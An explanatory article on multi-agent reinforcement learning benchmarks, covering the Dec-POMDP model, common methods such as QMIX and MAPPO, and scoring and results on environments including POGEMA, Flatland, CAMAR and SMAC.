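# What multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmarks test

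## What is a multi-agent reinforcement learning benchmark made of?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Each time the program acts, the world around it changes and it receives a number called the reward, which it learns to make as large as possible over time. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several of these programs in one world, where each one's actions change the situation the others face. Researchers want to use MARL for warehouse robots, trains, cars and team games, but they develop and compare their methods mostly in simulation, on a few dozen shared test problems called benchmarks.

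A benchmark consists of an environment (the simulated world and its rules), one or more scenarios (fixed task set-ups within that world) and rules for scoring. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments* describes one example, the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE), whose environment is a grid of shelves and corridors where robots drive. One scenario is a floor of 10 by 11 cells with two robots. The score is the sum of the rewards that all the robots collect. A different floor plan or a third robot makes a new scenario, and a method that does well on one scenario may do badly on another.

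### A warehouse, step by step

Each robot is an agent, and at every time step it can turn left, turn right, drive forward, or load/unload a shelf. At any time some shelves are on request, by default as many as there are robots. A robot that brings a requested shelf to a goal location earns a reward of 1, and the environment then draws a new request at random. The robot must return the delivered shelf to an empty spot before it can fetch another. Unloaded robots can drive underneath the shelves, while loaded ones have to keep to the corridors. Rewards are therefore rare, which is a large part of why the task is hard to learn.

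The state is a complete description of the warehouse at one moment: the position and direction of every robot, the position of every shelf, and which shelves are on request. A robot's observation covers only the 3 by 3 square of cells centred on itself, so the robot cannot see another robot two cells away.

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. A feed-forward policy uses only the current observation, while a recurrent policy also carries a memory of earlier ones. For example, a robot that passed an empty shelf spot four steps ago can go back to it on purpose only if its policy is recurrent.

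One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Many methods discount the return by multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, for some number $\gamma$ just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delivery 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 times as much as a delivery now.

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026), a paper on a benchmark of five-a-side battles, distinguishes a game step, in which all agents act once, from an agent step, which is one decision by one agent. With ten agents on the field, each game step contains ten agent steps, so a training budget of 40 million game steps is 400 million agent steps. Readers could therefore misread a budget given only in "steps" by a factor of ten.

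### The team problem and the game

The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions, and on nothing earlier. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the model as a tuple of nine parts, which in slightly simplified notation is

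$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

- $I$ is the set of agents: the robots.
- $S$ is the set of states, with a probability distribution over starting states: every possible arrangement of robots, shelves and requests.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the warehouse, chance enters when the environment draws a new request.
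- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive: everything its nine cells might contain.
- $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

At step $t$, the warehouse is in state $s_t$, and each robot $i$ has a history $h_i$ of its past actions and observations. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. All robots act at once. The environment then moves to a new state according to $T$, gives the team a reward, and gives each robot a new observation according to $O$. The team follows the joint policy $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, and the aim is to find the joint policy with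 the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right]$. The joint policy is decentralised because each factor in the product depends on only one robot's history.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this restriction makes the problem far harder. A single agent that sees the whole state can find its best policy in polynomial time. For two or more agents with partial views, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm and most likely means doubly exponential time in the worst case. The proof uses a puzzle in which two agents each learn the coordinates of one random square on a huge board and must name a tile for it. The team loses a point if the tiles differ when the squares are the same, or don't fit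 together when the squares are neighbours. Neither agent knows the other's square, so the pair can be sure of avoiding losses only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire board, and deciding whether such a tiling exists is itself very hard.

The search space is large even in toy problems. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and they act for five steps, then by Amato's formula each agent can have $1+2+4+8+16 = 31$ different observation histories. Each agent therefore has $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, about two billion, and the pair has $2^{62}$ joint policies, about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$.

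These hardness results describe worst cases, so a particular benchmark need not be hard in practice, as Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. For instance, if every agent can see the full state, the team problem becomes a single-agent problem with a large set of joint actions.

A stochastic game has the same parts, but each agent has its own reward function, $R_1, \dots, R_n$. If the agents have only partial views, it is called a partially observable stochastic game. A Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the reward functions are the same. RWARE is strictly a stochastic game, because only the robot that makes a delivery gets the point. If every robot got the point for every delivery, it would be a Dec-POMDP. Agents Lab uses the word "collaborative" for tasks like RWARE, where the agents' aims agree but their rewards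 differ.

The two teams in the five-a-side battles of *MARL-BattleGrounds* have opposed rewards. They receive a reward only at the end of a game, when the winners get $+1$ and the losers get $-1$, or both sides get 0 for a draw, so the two teams' rewards always sum to zero. A team's expected reward is therefore its win rate minus its loss rate, which is 0.3 for a team that wins 60% of its games and loses 30%. This number depends on the opponent. In a stochastic game, the best policy for one agent generally depends on what the others do, whereas "the best joint policy" is well defined in a Dec-POMDP.

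### Learning with more information than acting

A real robot has only its own sensor readings, but a simulator can give the learning algorithm every robot's observations and actions, and even the true state. Most MARL methods use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the algorithm may use all this information during training, but each robot afterwards acts on its own history alone. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined the phrase, and he applies it to any method that trains with information the agents lack when they act. That includes parameter sharing, where all the agents use one neural network that learns from all their experience.

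The alternatives have drawbacks. A central controller for ten robots with four actions each would have to choose among $4^{10}$, or about a million, joint actions at every step and stay in constant contact with every robot. Robots that learn entirely separately avoid these problems, but each robot's surroundings keep changing as the others learn.

Seven methods appear often in benchmark papers. Four estimate the return that would follow each action (the Q-value) and take the action with the highest estimate. Two others adjust the policy directly, using a critic, a second network that estimates the expected return.

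- **IQL** (independent Q-learning): each agent learns its own Q-values and treats the other agents as part of the environment.
- **VDN** (value decomposition networks): the agents' Q-values add up to a team value, and training fits the sum to the team's reward.
- **QMIX**: a mixing network replaces the sum, under the constraint that the team value never falls when one agent's value rises.
- **QPLEX**: a more flexible combination, which requires only that the agents' individually best actions together form the team's best joint action.
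- **IPPO** (independent proximal policy optimisation): each agent improves its policy in small, capped updates, with a critic that uses only that agent's own history.
- **MAPPO** (multi-agent PPO): the same capped updates, with one central critic that uses information from the whole team.
- **MAMBA**: the agents learn a model of the environment and train with its help, and they exchange messages while acting.

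### What the columns of a feature table mean

Papers that introduce a benchmark often include a feature table, a grid of ticks and crosses that compares the new environment with its competitors. Hawili and colleagues grade their environment and sixteen others on 22 features, with a third mark for "partial". *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a pathfinding benchmark, compares 28 environments in twelve columns. Five columns describe the agents' task, and the other seven describe the software or the scoring. Most of the ticks in those seven could change without any change to the task.

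| Column | Definition | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Agents have to find their way around; the accompanying text names only Flatland, Nocturne, RWARE and POGEMA as focusing on hard navigation | Task |
| Partially observable | An agent has no access to the full state and observes only its own surroundings | Task |
| Procedural generation | The environment creates its scenarios by algorithm instead of drawing on a predefined set | Task |
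| Requires generalization | No definition of its own; the text on procedural generation speaks of solving instances that differ from the training ones | Task |
| Induced behavior | What the reward encourages: cooperative (a shared reward or goal), competitive (one side's gain is another's loss) or mixed (no restriction on the agents' aims) | Task |
| Python based | The code is in Python, without bindings to other languages or external dependencies | Software |
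| Hardware-agnostic setup | Training and use need no particular type of hardware | Software |
| Performance >10K Steps/s | The simulator runs more than 10,000 steps per second | Software |
| Tests & CI | The code has automated tests and continuous integration, the practice of checking every change as it comes in | Software |
| PyPi Listed | The package is in PyPI, the public index of Python software, so one command installs it | Software |
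| Scalability >1000 Agents | The environment can handle more than 1,000 agents acting at the same time | Software |
| Evaluation protocols | The environment comes with tools that compute performance indicators and visualise behaviour | Scoring |

Some of the headings are easy to misread. "Performance" means the speed of the simulator, not how well agents play. "Scalability" also describes the simulator, so a tick does not mean that any method has learned to control a thousand agents. The marks are the authors' judgements of other people's software, so some may be wrong.

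### The environments

Several of the environments below exist in more than one version. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt some of them in JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of simulations in parallel on a graphics processor. In multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF), many agents must reach their goals on a map without colliding, and in the lifelong version each agent gets a new goal on arrival. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) moved the pathfinding problem from a grid to continuous space.

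| Environment | What the agents do |
|---|---|
| RWARE | Robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them and put them back |
| POGEMA | Agents solve MAPF, ordinary or lifelong, on grid maps of which they see only a part |
| CAMAR | Agents solve MAPF with continuous movements instead of steps from cell to cell |
| Flatland | Trains share a railway network and try not to block one another |
| Nocturne | Cars negotiate intersections and roundabouts modelled on recorded traffic |
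| Level-Based Foraging (LBF) | Agents collect food on a grid; a pick-up works only if the levels of the agents taking part add up to at least the food's level |
| Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE) | Particles on a plane cover landmarks, chase one another or pass messages |
| StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) | Each agent commands one unit in a skirmish against the built-in AI of the video game StarCraft II |
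| SMACv2 | The same kind of skirmish, with randomness added to the set-up |
| SMAX | An approximate JAX version of the SMAC battles that does without the StarCraft II engine |
| Google Research Football | Agents control players in a football simulator |
| MARL-BattleGrounds | Two teams of up to five fighters with different abilities battle for points |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo, MABrax | Each agent moves some of the joints of one simulated robot; MABrax is the JAX version |
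| Overcooked | Cooks prepare dishes together in a shared kitchen |
| Hanabi | Card players see everyone's hand except their own and play towards a common score |
| STORM | Agents gather resources on a grid, and what they hold fixes their move in a payoff game such as the prisoner's dilemma |
| Melting Pot | Agents play many different group games, some of them social dilemmas, alongside agents they did not train with |
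| MAgent | Large populations on a grid fight, hunt or gather food |
| Neural MMO | Agents compete for a shared pool of resources in a simple online role-playing world |

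## Which benchmarks test navigation?

Skrynnik and colleagues mark 25 of the 28 environments in their feature table as including navigation, but they count only four of those as hard navigation problems. In most of the other 21, agents move around, but the difficulty comes from something other than finding a path.

*CM3* (2018) tests navigation with "cooperative navigation", a version of an MPE task. Each agent is a circle on an open, unbounded plane and has one landmark to reach. At every step, its reward is the negative of its distance to the landmark, minus 1 if it bumps into another agent. An agent that heads straight for its landmark and swerves a little to avoid other agents should do well. The reward rises with each step toward the landmark, so the agent soon learns which way to go.

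Many situations in pathfinding benchmarks require one agent to move away from its goal so that another can pass. For example, two agents may meet in a corridor one cell wide, each with its goal behind the other. They have to settle which one backs up, perhaps ten cells, to a side opening where the other can pass.

### Multi-agent pathfinding

In multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF), agents move between locations on a graph, such as the free cells of a grid map. At each time step, every agent either waits or moves to a neighbouring location. The agents should all reach their own goals in as few steps as possible without colliding. In the lifelong version, an agent gets a new goal only when it reaches its current one, and this continues until the episode ends.

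Researchers evaluate ordinary MAPF by sum-of-costs, the total number of time steps the agents take to reach their goals, and by makespan, the arrival time of the last agent. Lower is better for both. They evaluate lifelong MAPF by throughput, the number of goals all agents together reach divided by the length of the episode, where higher is better.

Suppose agents B and C travel along a corridor, with C right behind B, and agent A has to cross it. If each agent were alone on the map, A would need 3 steps to reach its goal, B 5 and C 6, but if they took those paths together, A and B would reach the crossing at the same time.

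- If A goes first, B and C each wait one step. The arrival times are 3, 6 and 7, so the sum-of-costs is 16 and the makespan is 7.
- If B and C go first, A waits two steps. The arrival times are 5, 5 and 6, so the sum-of-costs is again 16, but the makespan is 6.

The two plans have the same sum-of-costs, but letting B and C through gives a shorter makespan. If the same three agents played the lifelong version and reached 32 goals between them in 256 steps, their throughput would be 32/256 = 0.125 goals per step.

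When agents can travel every connection in both directions, an algorithm can find some solution to a multi-agent path finding problem in polynomial time. Finding the fastest solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm stays fast on all large cases. *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that when some connections are one-way, even finding any solution is NP-hard in general, which matters for trains because they can't reverse.

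### POGEMA, step by step

POGEMA stands for Partially-Observable Grid Environment for Multiple Agents. Its world is a grid of free and blocked cells, and one time step goes like this:

1. Each agent receives three square matrices of zeros and ones, centred on itself, with sides of $2R+1$ cells. The user chooses the observation radius $R$. One matrix marks obstacles, one marks other agents, and one marks the agent's own goal. If the goal lies outside the square, the mark goes on the edge of the square, in the goal's direction. With $R=5$ each matrix is 11 by 11, so the agent receives 363 numbers.
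2. All agents choose at once whether to wait or to move to a neighbouring cell.
3. The environment blocks collisions. An agent that tries to enter an obstacle or leave the map stays where it is. If several agents want the same cell, they all stay where they are, though an optional setting lets one of them through.
4. An agent that reaches its goal gets a reward of 1, and otherwise gets 0. Methods that train on a team reward receive the number of goals reached at that step divided by the number of agents, so one arrival among eight agents is worth 0.125.

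Agents get no reward for moving closer to their goals, and the third matrix gives only a direction, which in a maze often points at a wall. In ordinary MAPF, the user also chooses whether agents disappear when they reach their goals or stay there. If they stay, an agent that arrives early can block a corridor for others.

Skrynnik and colleagues test on six sets of maps, with 3,376 episodes for ordinary MAPF.

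| Map set | Agents | Maps | Size in cells | What is on the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8 to 64 | 128 | 17×17 to 21×21 | Scattered obstacles of adjustable density |
| Mazes | 8 to 64 | 128 | 17×17 to 21×21 | Long corridors one cell wide |
| Warehouse | 32 to 192 | 1 | 33×46 | No narrow passages, but heavy traffic |
| Puzzles | 2 to 4 | 16 | 5×5 | Small hand-made patterns that agents can solve only by cooperating |
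| Cities | 1 | 8 | 256×256 | Large city maps |
| Cities-tiles | 64 to 256 | 128 | 64×64 | Pieces cut from the city maps, so that they can be crowded |

### Four of POGEMA's scores

POGEMA turns the raw measures into summary scores. Performance uses the Random and Mazes maps. For ordinary MAPF it is

$$\text{Performance} = \begin{cases} \text{SoC}_{\text{best}} / \text{SoC} & \text{if solved} \\ 0 & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

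where SoC is the sum-of-costs. For lifelong MAPF it is $\text{throughput}/\text{throughput}_{\text{best}}$. "Best" refers to the best method in the comparison and not to the best possible solution, so a method's score can fall when a stronger competitor joins.

Cooperation uses the same formulas on the Puzzles maps. The name is slightly misleading, because a method can lose points for wandering as well as for poor cooperation.

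Coordination is about collisions on the Random and Mazes maps:

$$\text{Coordination} = 1 - \frac{\text{collisions}}{\text{agents} \times \text{episode length}}$$

The environment blocks every collision, so this formula counts attempted collisions. Sixty-four agents make up to 8,192 decisions in a 128-step episode, so 400 attempted collisions would still give a score of 0.95. Agents that never moved would score a perfect 1, so the score means little without a success rate.

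Pathfinding puts a single agent on a large city map. The paper prints

$$\text{Pathfinding} = \begin{cases} \text{path cost} / \text{optimal path cost} \\ 0 & \text{if the agent finds no path} \end{cases}$$

and describes the score as higher the closer the path is to the optimal one. The two don't agree. No path is shorter than the optimal one, so the printed ratio is never below 1 and grows as the path gets worse. The planner RHCR, for example, needed 179.82 steps on average, practically the optimum, and VDN needed 1,609.50. As printed, the formula would give RHCR about 1.0 and VDN about 9.0, which makes one of the worst pathfinders look like the best. Turned upside down it gives 1.0 and 0.11, which fits the description and also matches the form of the Performance score. The printed version is almost certainly a slip.

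### Planners against learned methods on POGEMA

Skrynnik and colleagues compared twelve methods. Two of them, LaCAM for ordinary MAPF and RHCR for the lifelong version, are classical planners that involve no learning. Each is a central program that has access to the whole map and every agent's position and moves all the agents.

Five of the ten methods, IQL, VDN, QMIX, QPLEX and MAMBA, are general MARL methods. The other five are hybrids that combine learning with parts of classical search or with other techniques made for pathfinding. SCRIMP and DCC work on ordinary MAPF and let agents communicate. Follower, MATS-LP and Switcher work on lifelong MAPF without communication. In MATS-LP, each agent simulates its neighbours' likely moves before every step. Switcher alternates between a planning component and a learned one, and its variants, ASwitcher and LSwitcher, differ in how they switch.

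LaCAM and RHCR came first on Performance and Cooperation, and also on the Cities-tiles maps, which differ in structure from the training maps. On the Puzzles maps, LaCAM solved every ordinary instance with an average sum-of-costs of 21. SCRIMP solved 85% with a sum-of-costs of 78, and DCC solved 74% with 94. The five MARL methods solved between 35% and 51%. In an appendix, Skrynnik and colleagues write that QMIX cooperated best among these five, but in their table it has the lowest success rate and the highest sum-of-costs.

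The lifelong results put two abilities side by side, working around other agents in a tight space and finding a long way alone:

| Method | Kind | Throughput on Puzzles | Steps for one agent on Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHCR | Planner | 0.538 | 180 |
| MATS-LP | Hybrid | 0.394 | 180 |
| Follower | Hybrid | 0.319 | 181 |
| QMIX | MARL | 0.228 | 462 |
| QPLEX | MARL | 0.217 | 181 |
| LSwitcher | Hybrid | 0.206 | 473 |
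| ASwitcher | Hybrid | 0.164 | 341 |
| VDN | MARL | 0.144 | 1,610 |
| MAMBA | MARL | 0.133 | 416 |
| IQL | MARL | 0.125 | 901 |

In the QPLEX row, a single agent took nearly the shortest route, but two to four agents together on the 5 by 5 Puzzles maps reached only 40% as many goals as RHCR's agents, so most of QPLEX's weakness is in dealing with other agents. VDN did badly on both tests, so its low Puzzles score could come from poor route-finding or poor coordination. MATS-LP beat Follower on Puzzles, which suggests that predicting neighbours' moves helps in tight spaces, but it took about fifteen times as long to run the whole set (3.8 hours against 0.26).

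The single-agent results also depend a lot on the version of the task. In the same study, an ordinary-MAPF version of QPLEX needed 795 steps on the same city maps instead of 181. The claim that QPLEX can find paths is therefore too broad, even within one benchmark.

### What the learned methods were given

The MARL methods in these tables received considerably more information than the three matrices. Skrynnik and colleagues gave them the same input as Follower, which uses the full obstacle map to guide each agent towards its goal. For ordinary MAPF, they added the goals of nearby agents, without identifying which goal belongs to which agent. During training, QMIX and QPLEX also had access to the positions of all agents, goals and obstacles. Only Switcher had no map and had to build one from its agents' observations, which probably explains why its two variants needed two or three times the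 optimal number of steps on Cities.

So in these runs POGEMA hid the other agents but not the walls. A good single-agent score for QPLEX shows that it can follow guidance over a long distance, but is little evidence that it could explore an unknown maze. VDN's 1,610 steps look worse given that VDN had the guidance too.

Training budgets differed as well. IQL, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX trained for about a million environment steps, roughly five GPU-hours each, on small mazes with eight agents, after attempts with larger groups gave very low results. The tests then included up to 64 agents on the small maps and up to 256 on the city tiles. The hybrids used networks already trained by their original developers. The gap between LaCAM and QMIX therefore reflects LaCAM's central view of all agents and purpose-built algorithm as well as QMIX's modest training run. POGEMA is good at showing how far a decentralised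 method is from a strong planner, but finding out why takes further experiments.

### Flatland: trains that can't reverse

Flatland, a railway simulator developed by the Swiss Federal Railways, poses the vehicle re-scheduling problem. *Flatland Competition 2020* (2021) defines this problem as scheduling trips in a traffic network and re-scheduling them after a disruption, such as a breakdown. Trains run on a grid of rail cells, and at each step a train can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop or do nothing. Each train has an earliest departure time and a latest arrival time, and can break down at random.

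Rails leave far fewer moves open than a free grid, and *Flatland-RL* (2020) adds that some actions matter much more than others. Departure is the clearest example. A train uses the same "forward" action to enter the network and to drive through it, and *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 15% of a trained agent's forward actions were departures. But a train that departs at the wrong moment can meet an oncoming train on a single track. Unlike the two agents in the earlier corridor, neither train can back up, so the track stays blocked for the rest of the episode, which is called a deadlock.

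The 2021 competition, Flatland 3, scored trains by lateness. If train $i$ arrives at time $T_i$ and its latest arrival time is $B_i$, its reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } T_i \le B_i \\ B_i - T_i & \text{if it arrives late} \\ B_i - T_{\max} - d_i & \text{if it never arrives} \end{cases}$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the end of the episode and $d_i$ is the distance the train still had to go. With $N$ trains, the score for the episode is $1 + \frac{1}{N T_{\max}}\sum_i R_i$, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose 80 trains have 400 steps, and 20 of them never arrive. If each of those was due at step 300 and ends up 30 cells short, it gets $-130$, and the score is $1 - 2600/32000 \approx 0.92$. A quarter of the trains failed, and the score is still above 0.9.

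Planners from operations research, the field that develops algorithms for scheduling and logistics, have dominated these competitions. *Winning Solution of the AIcrowd SBB Flatland Challenge 2019-2020* (2021) describes the planner that won the first one. It searches for each train's shortest path through a graph of places and times, and the paper identifies that search as the bottleneck. The 2020 winner also planned paths one train after another, then improved parts of the plan and repaired it after breakdowns. Skrynnik and colleagues write that central planners won the competitions "by a large margin in both quality and speed".

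The 2021 competition had 15 stages of ten cases each, for a maximum of 150 points. The best planner scored 141.0 and the best reinforcement learning entry scored 27.9. Part of that gap comes from the rules. A team advanced to the next stage only if at least 25% of its trains arrived, so a team that failed an early stage scored nothing in the later ones.

Jiang and colleagues later built a learned controller that scored 125.3, which would have put it third, ahead of a planner that scored 118.0. It encodes each train's possible routes as a tree and looks more than ten branches ahead, whereas earlier learned entries typically looked three ahead. Fewer of its trains arrived than the planner's (66% against 77%), and the share fell from 94% with 7 trains to 39% with 425. This is a strong result for learning but not for decentralised execution, because each train can use all the other trains' observations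 while acting.

Castagna and colleagues have since reported a case where a learned controller beats a planner. They split the task between a policy that decides when a train departs and a policy that steers it afterwards, and trained both to imitate a tree search instead of learning directly from reward. They compared this controller with the 2020 winner's planner, Jiang and colleagues' network and two simple rules, on 50 random seeds at each of five levels with 7 to 80 trains. The planner delivered the most trains at the two easiest levels. In denser traffic the new controller delivered the most, including about half of the 80 trains at the hardest level, and left no more than four trains in deadlock on average.

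But all trains in this experiment had the same top speed, whereas in the competitions some were slower. Slower trains lengthen the episode and spread out the traffic. About 46 of 80 trains were active at the peak with the competition's mixture of speeds, compared with about 64 at constant speed. The planner and the older network were both built for the mixture, and did clearly worse at constant speed than in their original papers. The result shows that the learned controller copes better with this kind of crowding, but not that it would have won a competition. The researchers leave mixed speeds for future work. *Flatland-rl* (Egli, 2026) announces a new competition for both reinforcement learning and operations research, which may settle whether learned controllers can win under competition conditions.

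Flatland tests whether a method can avoid irreversible mistakes, which few other benchmarks do. It is a poor test of acting on partial information because the underlying task gives full information to a central planner, and the local observations are an adaptation for learning agents. The simulator is also very slow, so a weak result may partly reflect limited training.

### Nocturne: cars on recorded roads

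Nocturne simulates driving in two dimensions, with scenarios based on recorded traffic. A road already fixes most of a car's route, so timing and right of way are probably harder than finding a path. Nocturne therefore tests navigation in a different sense from POGEMA. A good score is evidence that a method can handle situations like those in the recordings, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform in mazes or warehouses.

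### CAMAR: pathfinding without a grid

Pshenitsyn and colleagues published CAMAR at the AAAI conference in 2026. It tests navigation on a continuous plane, which is closer to how real robots move than a grid of cells is. Every agent and obstacle is a circle, and walls are rows of small circles. An agent observes the nearest objects within a window, plus the direction of its goal.

An agent can move in one of two ways. In the simpler model it applies a force in any direction, and the simulator updates its velocity and then its position:

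$$\vec v \leftarrow (1-\text{damping})\,\vec v + \frac{\vec f^{\,\text{action}} + \vec f^{\,\text{contact}}}{m}\,dt, \qquad \vec x \leftarrow \vec x + \vec v\,dt$$

Here $m$ is the agent's mass, $dt$ is the length of a time step, and the simulator caps the speed. The other model is a robot with two driven wheels. The agent sets its forward speed and turning speed, so it can't slide sideways.

The contact force pushes overlapping circles apart. If two circles overlap by a depth $\delta > 0$, its size is

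$$f = f_0\, k \ln\left(1 + e^{\delta/k}\right)$$

and it is zero if they don't overlap. The constant $f_0$ sets the strength and $k$ the softness. For overlaps much deeper than $k$ the formula is close to $f_0\delta$, which is how a spring behaves. At the moment of contact the force jumps from zero to $f_0 k \ln 2$, about $0.69 f_0 k$, so it isn't perfectly smooth, though the jump is small if $k$ is. As printed, the equations for the wheeled robot leave the contact force out, so a collision would cost that robot reward without pushing it away.

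The reward at each step is the sum of four terms: 0.5 for being at the goal, another 0.5 if all agents are at their goals, $-1$ for touching anything, and an amount proportional to how much closer the agent got to its goal. The last term helps on open ground, but in a maze it penalises the agent whenever a detour takes it away from its goal.

Pshenitsyn and colleagues tested learned methods, planners and combinations of the two with 8 or 32 agents, on maps with random obstacles and in mazes. The planner RRT* grows a tree of random points through free space and keeps shortening its routes, while plain RRT takes the first route it finds. Both know the whole map but plan each agent's path without considering the other agents. A simple controller (PD) then steers the agent along its path. The combinations give RRT* paths to a learned policy as extra input. The learned methods include ISAC and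 MADDPG, which reuse stored experience. The success rate is the share of agents at their goals when the episode ends, and the coordination score uses POGEMA's formula.

| Method | Success, random obstacles | Success, mazes | Coordination, mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.830 | 0.568 | 1.000 |
| RRT* + MAPPO | 0.828 | 0.556 | 0.999 |
| RRT* + PD | 0.678 | 0.692 | 0.971 |
| RRT* + IPPO | 0.420 | 0.511 | 0.999 |
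| RRT + PD | 0.413 | 0.528 | 0.558 |
| IPPO | 0.410 | 0.213 | 1.000 |
| ISAC | 0.115 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| MADDPG | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.854 |

MAPPO beat the planners among random obstacles, but RRT* with the simple controller did best in the mazes, where knowing the route matters more. Planned paths more than doubled IPPO's success in mazes but did not help MAPPO. ISAC gets a perfect coordination score even though fewer than one in twenty of its agents reach their goals in the mazes, which shows the weakness of the coordination formula.

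The planners on POGEMA coordinate all the agents, while those on CAMAR plan for one agent and ignore the others. CAMAR's comparison includes no joint planner like LaCAM, so we can't conclude from it that learning beats planning once motion is continuous, or tell how far 0.830 is from what a good joint plan would achieve. IPPO and MAPPO also trained for 20 million steps per scenario, while ISAC and MADDPG trained for 2 million.

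The CAMAR paper also reports flowtime, which it defines as the average time an agent takes to reach its goal. The printed values run from about 970 to 2,950 in episodes of 160 steps, so they must be sums over the agents. Makespan hardly separates the methods, since it is 160 for almost all of them because at least one agent nearly always failed to arrive.

A smaller CAMAR experiment is closer to the corridor problem. Two agents have to pass each other in a narrow corridor with a central chamber that only the smaller agent fits into. IPPO did better with a separate network for each agent than with a shared one, presumably because the agents have different roles. MAPPO with separate networks failed. Pshenitsyn and colleagues suspect that its central critic handled the larger and more varied input poorly.

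CAMAR also has harder test tiers with unfamiliar maps. It is a good test of whether a method can steer smoothly among obstacles and other agents, but POGEMA's Puzzles maps are a better test of hard coordination.

### COMRAD: navigation from a first-person view

In all these environments the agents receive structured inputs such as matrices, distances or route trees. In COMRAD (Nguyen, Zhekov and Tomilin, ICML 2026) they see what a player of the video game Doom sees, a first-person view of a three-dimensional world. The scenarios are purely cooperative and use maps that a generator varies. Some give the agents different roles, some require them to act at the same moment, and some test navigation. The paper includes implementations of seven MARL methods, which train at about 25,000 frames per second, or a billion frames in roughly 11 hours. The paper reports that the scenarios are a significant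 challenge for current methods with centralised training and decentralised execution.

An agent with a first-person view has to work out where it is before it can plan a route, and it loses sight of a teammate who steps behind a wall. Robots face both problems, but grid benchmarks don't test them. These problems also make failures harder to interpret, because a team could fail a COMRAD scenario through poor vision, poor pathfinding or poor teamwork. Running the same scenario twice, once with images and once with the exact positions of walls and teammates, could help separate these causes. If the team still fails with exact positions, its vision isn't the main problem.

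## Do agents need to use what they observe?

Many tables comparing benchmarks have a column for partial observability. A tick there means that agents see only part of the state, but they may not need even that part. Researchers have examined this most closely on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the most widely used cooperative benchmark. On many of its maps, agents can learn to win without observing the battle.

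### Fourteen battles

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) was meant to give cooperative MARL a standard benchmark, because most earlier papers had used one-off toy problems. It uses only the micromanagement part of the video game StarCraft II, which is the control of individual units in a fight. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy units with hand-written rules. An episode ends when one side has no units left or when time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat.

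The map names mostly abbreviate the units, and the ratings reflect how well the methods of 2019 did.

| Map | Agents' team | Enemy team | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | The same | Easy |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | The same | Easy |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | The same | Easy |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | Easy |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | Easy |
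| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | Hard |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots | Hard |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | The same | Hard |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | Hard |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | Super hard |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | Super hard |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | Super hard |
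| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | Super hard |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | Super hard |

An agent sees units within a radius of 9 and can shoot up to a distance of 6. It receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each unit in sight, and the last action of each teammate in sight. It can't tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. At each step it moves in one of four directions, attacks a particular enemy or stops. The environment also lists the agent's legal actions, which include attacking an enemy only if that enemy is within range.

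Agents train on a reward for damage, kills and victory, but their score is the win rate. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reward scale as 10 for a kill and 200 for a win. Training pauses every 10,000 steps for 32 test games, so one game changes a test result by about 3 percentage points.

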